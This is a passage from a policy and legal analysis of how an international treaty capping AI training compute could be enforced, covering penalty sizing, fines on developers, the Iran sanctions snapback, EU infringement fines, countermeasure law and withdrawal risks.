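The objections to such strikes are serious. "Credible evidence" is less than proof, and chips doing lawful work can look much like chips doing forbidden work. Under the draft, a state that is attacked should not treat the attack as a provocation, but no nuclear power is likely to accept that about a strike on its own territory. Fear of an attack could also make a government hide its data centres or hurry to finish. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme. Destroying a data centre would also leave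 intact any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

Drafters also should not count force towards the $10 billion. Force is meant to stop a run, and the threat of it is least believable against the United States and China, the two states most able to break the cap. If the other penalties fall short against them, the small chance of war does not make up the difference. International law also may not permit the use of force.

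### Making the penalty reach the company

When a company carries out a forbidden training run, a penalty on its government may not affect the company at all. Suppose the company gains $5 billion and its government pays $10 billion to the other parties. Taxpayers bear the loss, while the company keeps its gain and has a strong incentive to repeat the breach. The treaty therefore has to require each government to pass laws that put the cost on the company.

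The simplest law would impose a fine on the company at least as large as the government's own penalty. But if the government recovers every dollar, it loses nothing by supervising badly. Drafters could make part of the penalty unrecoverable, say $1 billion of a $10 billion penalty, so that both the government and the company have something to lose. They should also forbid governments to refund the fine through subsidies or contracts, since a government might be tempted to do this for a national champion.

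Some companies, such as start-ups with few assets, couldn't pay a fine that large. A government can deal with this by requiring a deposit or insurance before training begins. It can also control access to the chips and computing power the company needs. Belfield suggests that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. Trager and co-authors would license large training runs and let cloud companies, which rent out computing power, refuse unlicensed customers. Losing the right to train large models could cost a developer more than any fine it could pay.

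Belfield also proposes recording who is responsible for each chip. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be held responsible, so sellers would have a reason to check their buyers. Without such a record, a company could buy chips through a firm with no assets and let that firm take the blame.

Penalties can also fall on individuals. An executive who receives a bonus for a successful model may not mind a fine that shareholders pay. If the executive is fined personally, the company can reimburse the fine more easily than it can make up for a prison sentence. Scher and colleagues note that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided fines and prison for disclosing nuclear secrets without permission, and they think penalties for forbidden AI research may need to be severe.

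If a government refuses to act against the company, the other parties can freeze the company's foreign assets or close their markets to it. This works well against a company that sells abroad, but poorly against one that depends on contracts from its own government.

### Whether fines in force could exceed the gain

Fines on AI developers already exist, although none is for breaching an international cap. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the act's rules on such models, for example by refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

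American state laws have much lower limits. California's law on frontier AI allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of its rules on transparency and reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The largest specialised AI developers now take in tens of billions of dollars a year, and big technology groups take in far more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, and a fine based on turnover is calculated on all of it, including advertising. The table compares the EU's maximum fine with the $10 billion needed to deter a breach that gains $5 billion and has a 50% chance of being discovered.

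| Yearly turnover | Largest fine at 3% | Share of turnover needed to reach $10 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 billion | $0.6 billion | 50% |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| $400 billion | $12 billion | 2.5% |

Even the largest EU fine would be far too small to deter the two smaller developers. It would not remove the profit from the breach even if discovery were certain, because only a developer with a turnover of at least $167 billion could be fined that much. The Commission could fine a group the size of Alphabet enough to deter this breach if it imposed nearly the maximum. But the earlier high estimate of the value of a commercial lead was $25 billion or more. Deterring a breach worth that much, at the same odds of discovery, would take a fine of at least $50 billion, four times the most such a group could owe.

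The American fines are too small to affect the calculation. At $1 million per violation, they would reach $10 billion only after 10,000 violations. The fines may still be adequate for the violations they punish, such as a missing safety document, if publicity provides most of the deterrence.

The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could matter more than the fine. If a quarter of the profit from a forbidden model came from Europe, an immediate ban there would cut the gain from $5 billion to $3.75 billion, and the penalty needed from $10 billion to $7.5 billion. Similar bans in every party's market would remove most of the commercial gain.

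Raising the percentage would help with specialised developers, but turnover is a poor measure of what a developer gains from a breach. A young company with few sales could gain as much from a forbidden model as an established one. A treaty would do better to set the fine at a fixed multiple of the estimated gain, with a percentage of turnover as a minimum. A government laboratory has no turnover, so the minimum would be zero and the penalty would have to fall on the state.

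## Deciding on the penalty, timing it and lifting it

A penalty of the right size and form deters a violator only if the violator expects the other parties to impose it. In the first example, a gain of 10 and a 50% chance of proving the breach required a penalty of just over 20. If the parties would agree to impose that penalty in only one of every four proven cases, the expected penalty would fall to about 2.5, and the parties would have to set the penalty above 80 to deter the breach. If the violator can block the decision, raising the penalty further will not deter it.

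### Who can start a penalty and who can stop it

Under GATT, any member could block a request to retaliate, including the country that had lost the case. That helps explain why members authorised retaliation only once. The WTO reversed the rule in 1995, and its members now authorise retaliation unless all of them object, including the country that requested it. Approval is therefore almost automatic, but this is of little use if the violator can block an earlier step. A losing government can still do so by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

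The UN Security Council can impose sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) uses its veto. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea this way in 2006, but a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. In February 2022, for example, Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw its troops from Ukraine.

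### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Russia or China might have vetoed new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the negotiators agreed on a "snapback", which would restore the old sanctions by default. The UN Security Council included it in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" (UN News, 2025). The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, or the sanctions would return. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, a power that Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) calls a "reverse veto".

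France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, less than two months before their right to do so expired. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to continue sanctions relief. A week later, the Security Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for more time by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions ‘Snapback’ Deadline* (2025). The sanctions returned that weekend.

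Iran's president called the return of sanctions "unfair, unjust and illegal", Rudaw reported. Iran, Russia and China argued that the three European countries had lost the right to trigger the snapback because they had broken the deal themselves and skipped steps in its dispute procedure. The resolution's wording favours the Europeans, because it requires only that a participant believes another has seriously failed to perform. But the sanctions work only if other states apply them, and China, which buys most of Iran's oil exports, doesn't accept that they are back in force. Iran also responded by announcing that it would suspend a new inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which made its nuclear programme harder to monitor.

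The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried in 2020 to trigger its snapback, which would have restored UN sanctions. The attempt failed because most Security Council members held that the United States was no longer a participant, and the sanctions stayed suspended. An AI treaty with a snapback would have to specify who may trigger it, including whether a party that is itself in breach may do so. It should also state that inspections continue while a penalty is in force.

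### When the United States or China is the violator

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and makes every proactive decision by consensus. Scher and colleagues say this rule covers challenge inspections, and on a plain reading it also covers penalties and findings of a violation.

| Decision rule | Result if the members disagree | Can a violator with a vote block the penalty? |
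|---|---|---|
| **GATT before 1995** | No retaliation | Yes |
| **WTO** | Retaliation goes ahead | Not by voting, but it can block the ruling |
| **Security Council** | No sanctions | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
| **Iran snapback** | Sanctions return | No |
| **MIRI draft** | No penalty | Yes, if it is on the Executive Council |

Suppose the United States suspects a secret training run in China. China could protect the run by refusing to approve the inspection, then the finding, then the penalty, because the draft doesn't require an accused member to abstain. The United States could do the same if China suspected it. Yet disagreement between the two countries would stop a declared run between the draft's two thresholds, because such a run can't start until inspectors from both countries have approved it in writing.

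Either of the two strongest parties could still penalise the other alone, and every penalty between them would be decided this way. Each would run its own verification programme and could respond to what it found with sanctions or, as a last resort, force under Article XII. A country that used force could then veto any finding that it had done so wrongly.

Taking away the accused member's vote would not help in a council of two, because the accuser would be the only judge. The forerunner of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe used such a rule to suspend Yugoslavia in 1992, but that body had about fifty members. A snapback that either country could trigger has the same defect, since each could punish the other on suspicion alone.

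Drafters could let a panel of technical experts decide whether a breach has occurred. If the panel found one, the penalty would start unless the United States and China both voted to stop it, so neither country could impose or block a penalty alone. The draft has a limited precedent for acting before a vote. When waiting would be dangerous, the head of its technical body can change the training thresholds immediately, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council extends it.

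Either country could still try to disable the panel by refusing to appoint experts, as the United States did with the Appellate Body. The parties should therefore appoint the experts and their substitutes when the treaty takes effect and let them serve until somebody replaces them.

### How the European Union fines its members

The European Union has a published formula for fining states. If a member ignores a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the European Commission can take it back to court under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. The Commission can propose a lump sum for the time the state has already spent in breach and a daily payment until it complies. The European Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions proposed by the Commission* (2025) requires the daily payment to exceed the state's benefit from the breach and to discourage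 it from repeating the breach. The calculation is:

Daily payment = flat rate × seriousness × duration × ability to pay

Lump sum = lower flat rate × seriousness × ability to pay × days in breach

Seriousness is scored from 1 to 20 and duration from 1 to 3. Ability to pay is the state's economic output divided by the average for EU members. The European Commission used to include population too, but in 2024 the Court objected that a larger population doesn't necessarily make a state better able to pay. The Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) sets the flat rates at €3,560 for the daily payment and €1,190 for the lump sum. It puts ability to pay at 0.03 for Malta, 0.31 for Hungary and 6.49 for Germany.

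Suppose Hungary has been in breach for 400 days, and the Commission rates seriousness at 10 and duration at 2. The daily payment is 3,560 × 10 × 2 × 0.31, or €22,072. The lump sum is 1,190 × 10 × 0.31 × 400, or about €1.48 million, which is above Hungary's minimum of €1.03 million. Germany would pay about €462,000 a day for the same breach.

The Commission's formula doesn't include the state's benefit from the breach, although the payment is supposed to exceed it. With the highest ratings for seriousness and duration, Hungary would pay about €66,000 a day, or €24 million a year. If breaking the law were worth €100 million a year to its government, it would keep most of that gain after paying the fine. When a state has ignored a judgment, the Court can set a higher fine because it isn't bound by the Commission's proposal.

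*European Commission v Ireland* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) shows how the two payments work separately. Ireland missed an August 2022 deadline for adopting EU rules on work-life balance for parents and carers. The Commission later asked for €14,850 a day, but dropped that request after Ireland complied in March 2024. It still asked for a lump sum of €3,300 for each of the 581 days of delay, or about €1.9 million.

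### What France and Hungary did after being fined

In 1991, the Court found that France had failed to stop its fishing industry from landing and selling undersized fish. France still hadn't fully complied by 2005, when the Court imposed both kinds of payment together for the first time. In *Commission v France*, it ordered a €20 million lump sum and €57.8 million for every six months the breach continued. France paid the lump sum and one half-yearly instalment, about €78 million in all, and improved its controls enough to avoid a second.

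Hungary held out longer. The Court ruled against its asylum system in December 2020 and, in June 2024, fined the country a lump sum of €200 million plus €1 million a day for ignoring that judgment. The Court called the breach "unprecedented and extremely serious" in its press release on *Commission v Hungary* (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Asylum policy*, 2024). The Commission had proposed roughly €1 million plus just over €16,000 a day, according to Telex's *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary* (2024).

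Viktor Orbán's government missed the first deadline for paying the lump sum (Liboreiro, *Hungary misses first deadline to pay €200 million fine imposed by ECJ*, 2024). The Commission then deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. By June 2026 the total had reached about €930 million, according to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel*. Péter Magyar, who replaced Orbán after the April 2026 election, wanted a settlement by the end of the year that would also keep the southern border closed to illegal migration (444, *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter a napi 1 millió eurós uniós kényszerítő*, 2026). In December, Magyar Nemzet's *Orbán Anita lebuktatta a kormányt* (2026) reported there was still no agreement.

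Over a year, the daily payments add up to about 0.18% of Hungary's output. The same share of China's output would be about $34 billion, more than three times the $10 billion penalty in the earlier example. The EU solved the collection problem by deducting the money, but Orbán's government still kept its policy for almost two years. Two cases aren't enough to establish why France gave way and Hungary didn't. But Orbán had made migration policy central to his politics, and fishing rules were never that important to a French president. A government that regarded AI as vital to its security would probably be at least as stubborn as Orbán's.

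### Setting the clock for a training run

EU and WTO procedures give a government time to change its law. In that time, 10,000 H100s running at full speed could exceed the MIRI draft's cap many times over.

| Step | Time allowed | Training that 10,000 H100s could do, as a multiple of the cap |
|---|---:|---:|
| MIRI draft: open a suspected site to inspectors | 24 hours | 0.9 |
| MIRI draft: acknowledge another party's concern | 36 hours | 1.3 |
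| MIRI draft: explain | 5 days | 4.3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: explain | 10 days | 8.6 |
| Iran snapback: decide on continued relief | 30 days | 26 |
| EU: comply before the Commission sues (Irish case) | 2 months | About 50 |
| WTO: comply after a ruling | About 15 months | About 390 |

Real runs are slower, but the longer periods are still too long. Even the MIRI timetable is too slow for a large cluster, which could exceed the cap before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. Scher and colleagues accept that five days may be too long. The 24-hour deadline for access starts only when the Executive Council calls for an inspection, and the draft doesn't say how soon the Council must decide whether to do so. If the Council waits for the explanation first, the accused government could keep inspectors out for six days, even if the Council then decides immediately.

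The duty to stop training that breaches the agreement should apply immediately. Any cure period should cover only later steps, such as correcting a register or explaining how the breach happened. A government whose report is late can have a few extra days, as long as inspectors can visit in the meantime.

The penalty also has to count from the day the breach began. Suppose a secret training run takes 12 days and a tribunal rules a month after it ends. If the penalty covered only training after the ruling, the violator would owe nothing. The WTO has this problem because its remedies aren't retrospective, and the EU only partly avoids it. When a state ignores a judgment, the Commission counts the days from that judgment, so the lump sum doesn't cover the original breach.

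A lump sum and a daily payment would suit an AI treaty, but drafters should calculate them differently. Once the other parties have proved a breach, the violator can no longer hope to escape detection, so the daily payment only has to exceed what another day of breach is worth to the violator, provided the others can collect it. A forbidden model that earns $5 billion over a six-month lead earns about $27 million a day, so a daily payment of $30 million would make it unprofitable to go on selling the model. The lump sum has to remove what the violator earned before discovery and be large enough to make up for the breaches nobody proves.

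### Acting before anyone has proved a breach

Courts can order temporary measures before they decide a case. The International Court of Justice does so when waiting could cause irreparable harm, and since 2001 it has held that these orders are binding. The EU's Court of Justice imposed the daily fine on Poland for ignoring an interim order, more than a year and a half before it ruled on the case itself in June 2023.

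The argument for such measures is stronger for AI, because a late ruling can't undo a finished training run. The MIRI draft already lets its technical body pause a declared run that shows worrying capabilities. A treaty could also let that body halt training at a suspected secret site while inspectors investigate.

A mistake would be cheap if the halt is narrow. At $2 an hour for each H100, stopping 10,000 of them for ten days costs about $4.8 million. Suppose that halting a real breach avoids an expected harm of $100 million, the lowest estimate of the catastrophe risk in the earlier table. If r is the chance that the suspicion is correct, H the harm avoided and C the cost of the halt, stopping the chips is worthwhile when:

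r × H ≥ (1 − r) × C

With these numbers, r only has to be about 5%. If the order covered a million chips and avoided the same harm, the halt would cost $480 million and r would have to be 83%. The larger order might also interrupt services that hospitals and businesses rely on. Drafters should therefore demand more evidence for a broad shutdown than for a halt at one site.

If accusations are easy to make, a government could repeatedly accuse a rival to delay its lawful projects or get inspectors into its data centres. Frequent mistakes would also weaken deterrence. A halt should therefore expire after a few days unless the technical body finds grounds to renew it, and a party that inspectors clear should receive compensation. Governments might keep honest suspicions to themselves if the accuser always had to pay, so a common fund could cover honest mistakes, with the accuser paying only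 for reckless or knowingly false accusations.

Before a finding of breach, the parties should use only measures they can reverse. They can switch chips back on and unfreeze money with interest, but they can't take back information that inspectors have seen or repair a data centre they have bombed.

### Lifting the penalty

A violator has little reason to comply if the penalty stays the same whatever it does. Suppose a forbidden model would bring the violator a further gain of 5 and the total penalty is 12. The table shows only the violator's gains and losses after discovery.

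| Penalty lifted if the violator gives up the model | It keeps the model | It gives up the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −7 | −12 |
| Half | −7 | −6 |
| All | −7 | 0 |

If none of the penalty is lifted, the violator is better off keeping the model. If half is lifted, it is slightly better off giving the model up. Lifting the whole penalty gives it an even stronger reason to give the model up, but a government could then train in secret and give up the model only if caught. The lump sum should therefore remain due, but the daily payment and any embargo should end when the violator complies.

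The rule for lifting a penalty matters as much as the rule for imposing it. The reverse veto made the UN sanctions on Iran easy to restore but hard to remove, since ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto. If Iran's leaders expect the sanctions to stay whatever they do, they have little reason to make concessions. The MIRI draft sets conditions for ending protective actions but none for ending the other penalties. The panel that starts a penalty could also certify that the violator has complied, and the penalty would then end unless the United States and China both voted to keep it.

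*The Commission as a recovery authority for infringement penalties* explains that in the EU, the Commission decides when a state has remedied its breach, and the state can challenge that decision in court. In Hungary's case, Magyar suggested that a change might have to be in force for only one day to end the fine, and that Hungary could then adopt an equally strict rule that worked slightly differently. The Commission insists on full compliance first, according to a Euronews report republished by HeadTopics as *توافق پوتنسیال مجارستان و بروکسل برای پایان جریمه میلیاردی مهاجرت*. An AI developer could try something similar by shutting down a hidden cluster for an inspection and restarting it the next day. Compliance therefore has to last for some time before the whole penalty ends.

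Proof that the violator has given up its chips is fairly straightforward. Inspectors can count them and compare their serial numbers with purchase records. Proving deletion is much harder, because the parameters of a model like DeepSeek-V3 take up less than a terabyte and fit on one portable drive. Several kinds of evidence could still count together:

- Inspectors watch the violator erase its storage, and examine records of any copies sent elsewhere.
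- Staff who trained the model give interviews, with the protection that the draft offers to whistleblowers.
- The violator accepts closer monitoring of its large clusters, since it would need many chips to use a hidden copy on a large scale.
- A senior official signs a declaration that no copies remain, and the treaty treats a false declaration as a separate and graver breach.

None of this can rule out a hidden copy of the model. Such a copy may stay valuable for longer under a cap than without one, because rivals can't lawfully train larger models to catch up. The other parties should therefore lift penalties in stages. They could lift part of an embargo when the violator hands over its chips and the saved copies it admits to having, and the rest after several years of clean inspections.

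## Checking the upper limits: law, cost to the enforcers and willingness to join

The deterrence formulas can produce a penalty that the parties could never use. International law limits what states may do to each other after a breach. Carrying out the penalty may harm the enforcers more than they will accept, and a state that fears the penalty may leave the treaty or never join. Drafters should compare the calculated penalty with all three limits, because the lowest limit determines how much deterrence they get.

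### Responses that need no legal justification

A state can respond to a breach with retorsion, an act that is unfriendly but breaks no promise. The United Nations commentary on state responsibility lists withdrawing voluntary aid, limiting diplomatic contacts and some embargoes as examples. A country that has never promised to sell chips to a rival can stop selling them, and no rule of proportionality limits the embargo.

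A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if the other state had not broken the law first. Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves is probably a countermeasure, and so is suspending landing rights that a treaty guarantees. In a paper on how to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the EU adds a category between the two for measures that infringe a treaty duty but are allowed by the same treaty, such as a trade ban under a treaty's security exception.

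The same chip embargo can fall into any of these categories. If an AI treaty promises its members access to chips as a reason to join, cutting off a violator breaks that promise. The embargo is then lawful only if the treaty authorises it or it meets the conditions for a countermeasure.

### The conditions for a countermeasure

The International Law Commission set out these conditions in Articles 49 to 54 of its 2001 articles:

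- **Aim** (Article 49). A state may act only to make the violator stop the breach and make reparation. It may not punish. Its measures have to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- **Forbidden means** (Article 50). A state may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the inviolability of diplomats.
- **Size** (Article 51). The countermeasure has to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how grave the breach was and which rights are at stake.
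- **Procedure** (Article 52). The injured state first asks the violator to comply, announces its plans and offers to negotiate. It may take urgent steps, such as a temporary asset freeze, before announcing them. It has to suspend its measures if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the violator obstructs the case.
- **End** (Article 53). The measures stop as soon as the violator has met its obligations.
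- **Other states** (Article 54). The articles leave open what states that suffered no injury may do.

A deterrent penalty is hard to reconcile with these rules. In the first example, the harm was 4, but deterrence required a penalty of more than 20. Article 51 starts from the injury of 4, which does not include the violator's gain or the breaches nobody caught. A lump sum still owed after the violator has complied and paid for the harm would be punishment.

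Enforcers also act at their own risk. If the accused state is innocent, the countermeasure is itself a breach, even if the accuser made an honest mistake. Suppose a freeze causes the target a loss of 20, and there is an 80% chance that the evidence is right. The accuser then has a 20% chance of owing 20, an average loss of 4. This gives a cautious government a reason to wait for better evidence, which may arrive after the training run has finished.

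In 2023, the United States took countermeasures against Russia, which had suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The US government called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld treaty notifications and missile test data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons. These measures were careful, since Washington could reverse them all, but they left both sides knowing less about each other. That is another reason for inspections under an AI treaty to continue during a dispute.

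### How judges decide what is proportionate

The *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) arose because Pan American planned to fly passengers from the US west coast to Paris and move them to a smaller plane in London. France refused to allow the change. The United States responded with an order suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. According to the full award, *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*, an airline could change planes in London as long as it still offered one continuous service, so the United States was right about the main question.

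The American response hurt the French airline more than France's refusal hurt Pan American, but the arbitrators concluded that the measures did "not appear to be clearly disproportionate". They thought they had to consider the importance of the principle as well as the two airlines' losses, because the United States had built its aviation policy on similar agreements with many other countries. They admitted that their judgment was very approximate, and one of the three, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about it.

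The International Court of Justice was stricter in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, and Hungary later abandoned its part. Czechoslovakia went ahead alone and diverted most of the river's water onto its own territory. The judges held that Hungary had broken the treaty without justification, but that Czechoslovakia's response was disproportionate. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the ecology of the land along the river.

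Neither case produced a formula for proportionality. *Air Services* supports a strong response to a forbidden training run, because it lets the responding state cite the importance of the cap as well as its own losses. Article 51 also refers to the gravity of the breach, and few breaches would be graver than one that put everyone at risk. But no tribunal has approved a countermeasure on the ground that most breaches go undetected. If the other parties can prove only one forbidden run in ten, the penalty formula multiplies the penalty by ten, and a government that relied on general international law to justify that multiple could not know whether a tribunal would accept it.

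*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* shows why enforcers need to choose their penalties carefully. Halting sales of new chips denies the violator something it wanted to buy, but remotely disabling chips that run its hospitals would harm its population and might violate human rights, however serious the breach.

### Who may respond

Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. Article 48 lets other states demand that a violator stop and make reparation if it broke a duty that protects a common interest. The article does not expressly allow them to suspend their own duties towards the violator to force it to comply.

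States have sometimes done so anyway. In 1982, European countries, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with Argentina after it seized the Falkland Islands. In 1998, the British government planned to give Yugoslavia the twelve months' notice that an aviation agreement required before banning its flights, but then banned them immediately. It argued that President Milošević's record on human rights had forfeited the notice on "moral and political grounds". Lawyers find such cases hard to interpret, partly because that argument is not quite a claim of legal right.

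The Commission's 2000 draft would have let uninjured states take countermeasures after serious breaches. China asked for the provision to be deleted, arguing that only the injured state could act, and the final articles left the question open. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, still finds too little evidence of such a right, though support has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Lim and Mitchell, in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations*, think the current rules do not exclude such a right. Delerue counts eleven governments that had commented on the question for cyberattacks by February 2025, each with a different position.

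Members of an AI treaty may be able to avoid this dispute. Under Article 42, a breach injures every party if it radically changes the position of all the others with respect to keeping their own promises. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, where each state gives up weapons only because the others do. A training cap works similarly, so one secret run above it could injure every member, though a late report would not. The treaty should state which breaches injure every member, because the right of states outside it to help would still be uncertain.

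### Suspending the treaty itself

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows another response to a material breach, which it defines as a rejection of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured state may suspend all or part of it, or end it. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do the same if they all agree. A single party can suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position.

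Suspension, unlike a countermeasure, lifts the victim's duty while it lasts, so the victim could use it to carry out a dangerous training run of its own. To prevent this, drafters can separate the parts of the treaty so that a breach lets the other parties suspend chip sales and shared benefits but never the cap or the inspections. Article 60 allows such special terms.

The procedure is also slow, because a state normally has to give at least three months' notice. In that time, 10,000 H100s running at full speed could reach the MIRI draft's cap nearly 80 times over. The Convention has an exception for special urgency, but the parties should not have to argue about whether it applies.

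### Agreeing to harsher penalties in advance

Most of these limits are default rules. Under Article 55 of the Commission's articles, special rules that states agree among themselves take precedence. EU members have replaced countermeasures against each other with court judgments and fines, and those fines can exceed the harm caused by the breach. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise agree to base a penalty on the violator's gain, multiply it to account for breaches that go undetected, and keep it due after the violator complies.

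States that want an AI treaty's penalties to replace the general rules on countermeasures would have to say so clearly. A special rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or the parties meant to exclude the general rule. In a 2007 dispute between Mexico and two food companies, Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, arbitrators found that the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did not mention countermeasures, so they applied the general rules. If an AI treaty lists only a fine, a violator and its accuser could disagree over whether paying it rules out an asset freeze.

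Penalties against a government may violate rights that its companies hold separately. Mexico taxed certain sweeteners and defended the tax as a countermeasure against the United States. In 2008, arbitrators in a case brought by Corn Products International held that NAFTA gave investors their own rights, which a countermeasure against their government could not remove. An AI developer whose assets were frozen could try the same argument under an investment treaty. The parties should therefore agree that authorised penalties override such claims, and should give up any right to challenge those penalties at the WTO.

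States cannot consent to consequences that violate peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty can override, such as the prohibition of aggression. This prohibition is a serious problem for the military strikes that Article XII of the MIRI draft allows. A party might argue that the target consented by joining, but lawyers dispute how far consent given years earlier can justify force, and a state that never joined has not consented at all. A treaty can therefore raise the legal limit on fines and embargoes much further than the limit on force.

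### When the enforcers would rather forgive

A lawful penalty still fails if the other parties prefer to forgive the breach. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, makes this a test of treaty design in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). A penalty passes if it is renegotiation-proof, meaning that after a breach the victims would rather impose it than agree with the violator to cancel it and start again.

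The repeated game described earlier fails the test. Each state gets 6 a year if both comply and 2 if both breach, and the threat is that a breach ends cooperation forever. After a breach, the victim can carry out the threat and get 2 a year, or resume cooperation and get 6, so it forgives. The violator expects this and is not deterred.

Suppose the violator instead has to comply for one year while the victim does not, after which both comply again. The victim gets 10 in that year, so it has no reason to forgive. The violator gets nothing, but accepts this if it is patient enough, because refusing would only postpone its return to 6 a year. The breach gained it 4 in one year and loses it 6 in the next, so this penalty deters it only if it values next year's benefits at 67% of this year's or more. The permanent threat requires only 50%, so the credible penalty deters fewer governments.

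Under a training cap, the victim's year of freedom would mean another dangerous training run. Money is a safer way to reward the enforcers. Suppose trade sanctions would cost the violator 20 and the enforcers 8. Both sides would gain from cancelling them. If the violator paid the enforcers 5 in cash to do so, it would be 15 better off and they would be 13 better off. If the penalty is instead a deposit of 20 that goes to the enforcers, they would accept no less than 20 to give it up, so the violator would gain nothing by buying its way out.

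Brazil's cotton dispute with the United States ended much like the sanctions example, because Brazil gave up its announced retaliation in return for yearly cash payments.

Enforcers have a reason to accept some cost, because forgiving one breach invites others. Suppose sanctions cost them 40 cents for every dollar the violator loses, and they think keeping the cap credible is worth $6 billion. They would then be willing to impose a loss of up to $15 billion. Writing a $50 billion penalty into the treaty would not make them go further, and if they had to choose between the full penalty and none, they would choose none.

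Barrett finds that this problem tends to grow with the number of parties, leaving a choice between a demanding treaty with few members and an undemanding one with many. A cap that depends mainly on the United States and China is less exposed to this problem, but if either country breaks it, the other may have to bear most of the cost of the penalty.

### The case for tolerating some breaches

George Downs and David Rocke argue in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) that the best penalty may be too small to prevent every breach. They are writing about trade agreements, which leaders sign without knowing how much pressure they will later face from industries at home. If the penalties are very high, a government may refuse to sign, or a breach it could not politically avoid may start a long trade war.

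Suppose joining a trade agreement is worth 2 a year to a government in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, the government would gain 30 by protecting a struggling industry, which the agreement forbids. If the penalty is 10, it breaks the rule that year and accepts the penalty. Compared with staying out, it gains 18 over the decade and loses 10, so it joins. If the penalty is 40, it would keep the rule and forgo the 30. That would leave it 12 worse off over the decade than staying out, so it doesn't join. The lower penalty therefore allows one breach a decade but keeps the government in the agreement.

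The argument works because a tariff is public and other countries can survive a year of it. It also applies to late reports under an AI treaty, but not to a secret training run above the cap, because a single breach of that kind could cause the catastrophe or give the violator a permanent lead.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows how little a penalty achieves if a state can avoid it by leaving. The protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its allowance would lose 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. For example, a country that emitted 110 with an allowance of 100 would lose 13. It also had to submit a plan for complying and could not sell emission permits.

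The extra 30% was equivalent to about 5.4% annual interest over five years. A country could postpone the debt again by exceeding its next allowance too. It could also bargain for a larger allowance to cancel the deduction, or refuse to accept an allowance at all. Japan and Russia took on no targets for the second period, so they had no allowance that a deduction could reduce.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose well above it. In December 2011, its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and put the cost of meeting the target at about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the protocol's first commitment period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target. If a treaty punished a forbidden training run by reducing the violator's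 future computing allowance, the violator could likewise withdraw before the reduction applied, and it would already have its model.

### Why leaving the ozone treaty was costly

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty made it expensive to stay outside by banning members from trading those chemicals, and some products containing them, such as refrigerators, with countries that had not joined. From 1991, a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes.

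Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit. The threat to apply them was credible because members lost little by doing so and protected their industries from competitors that avoided the rules. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners and so a stronger reason to join.

AI is a harder case because nobody has a substitute for a model that might give its owner a military lead. Companies were already developing substitutes for the chemicals the protocol banned, so complying cost far less than many had feared. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would still use the same incentive as the protocol, at least against states that depend on imported chips.

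### Leaving before the penalty applies

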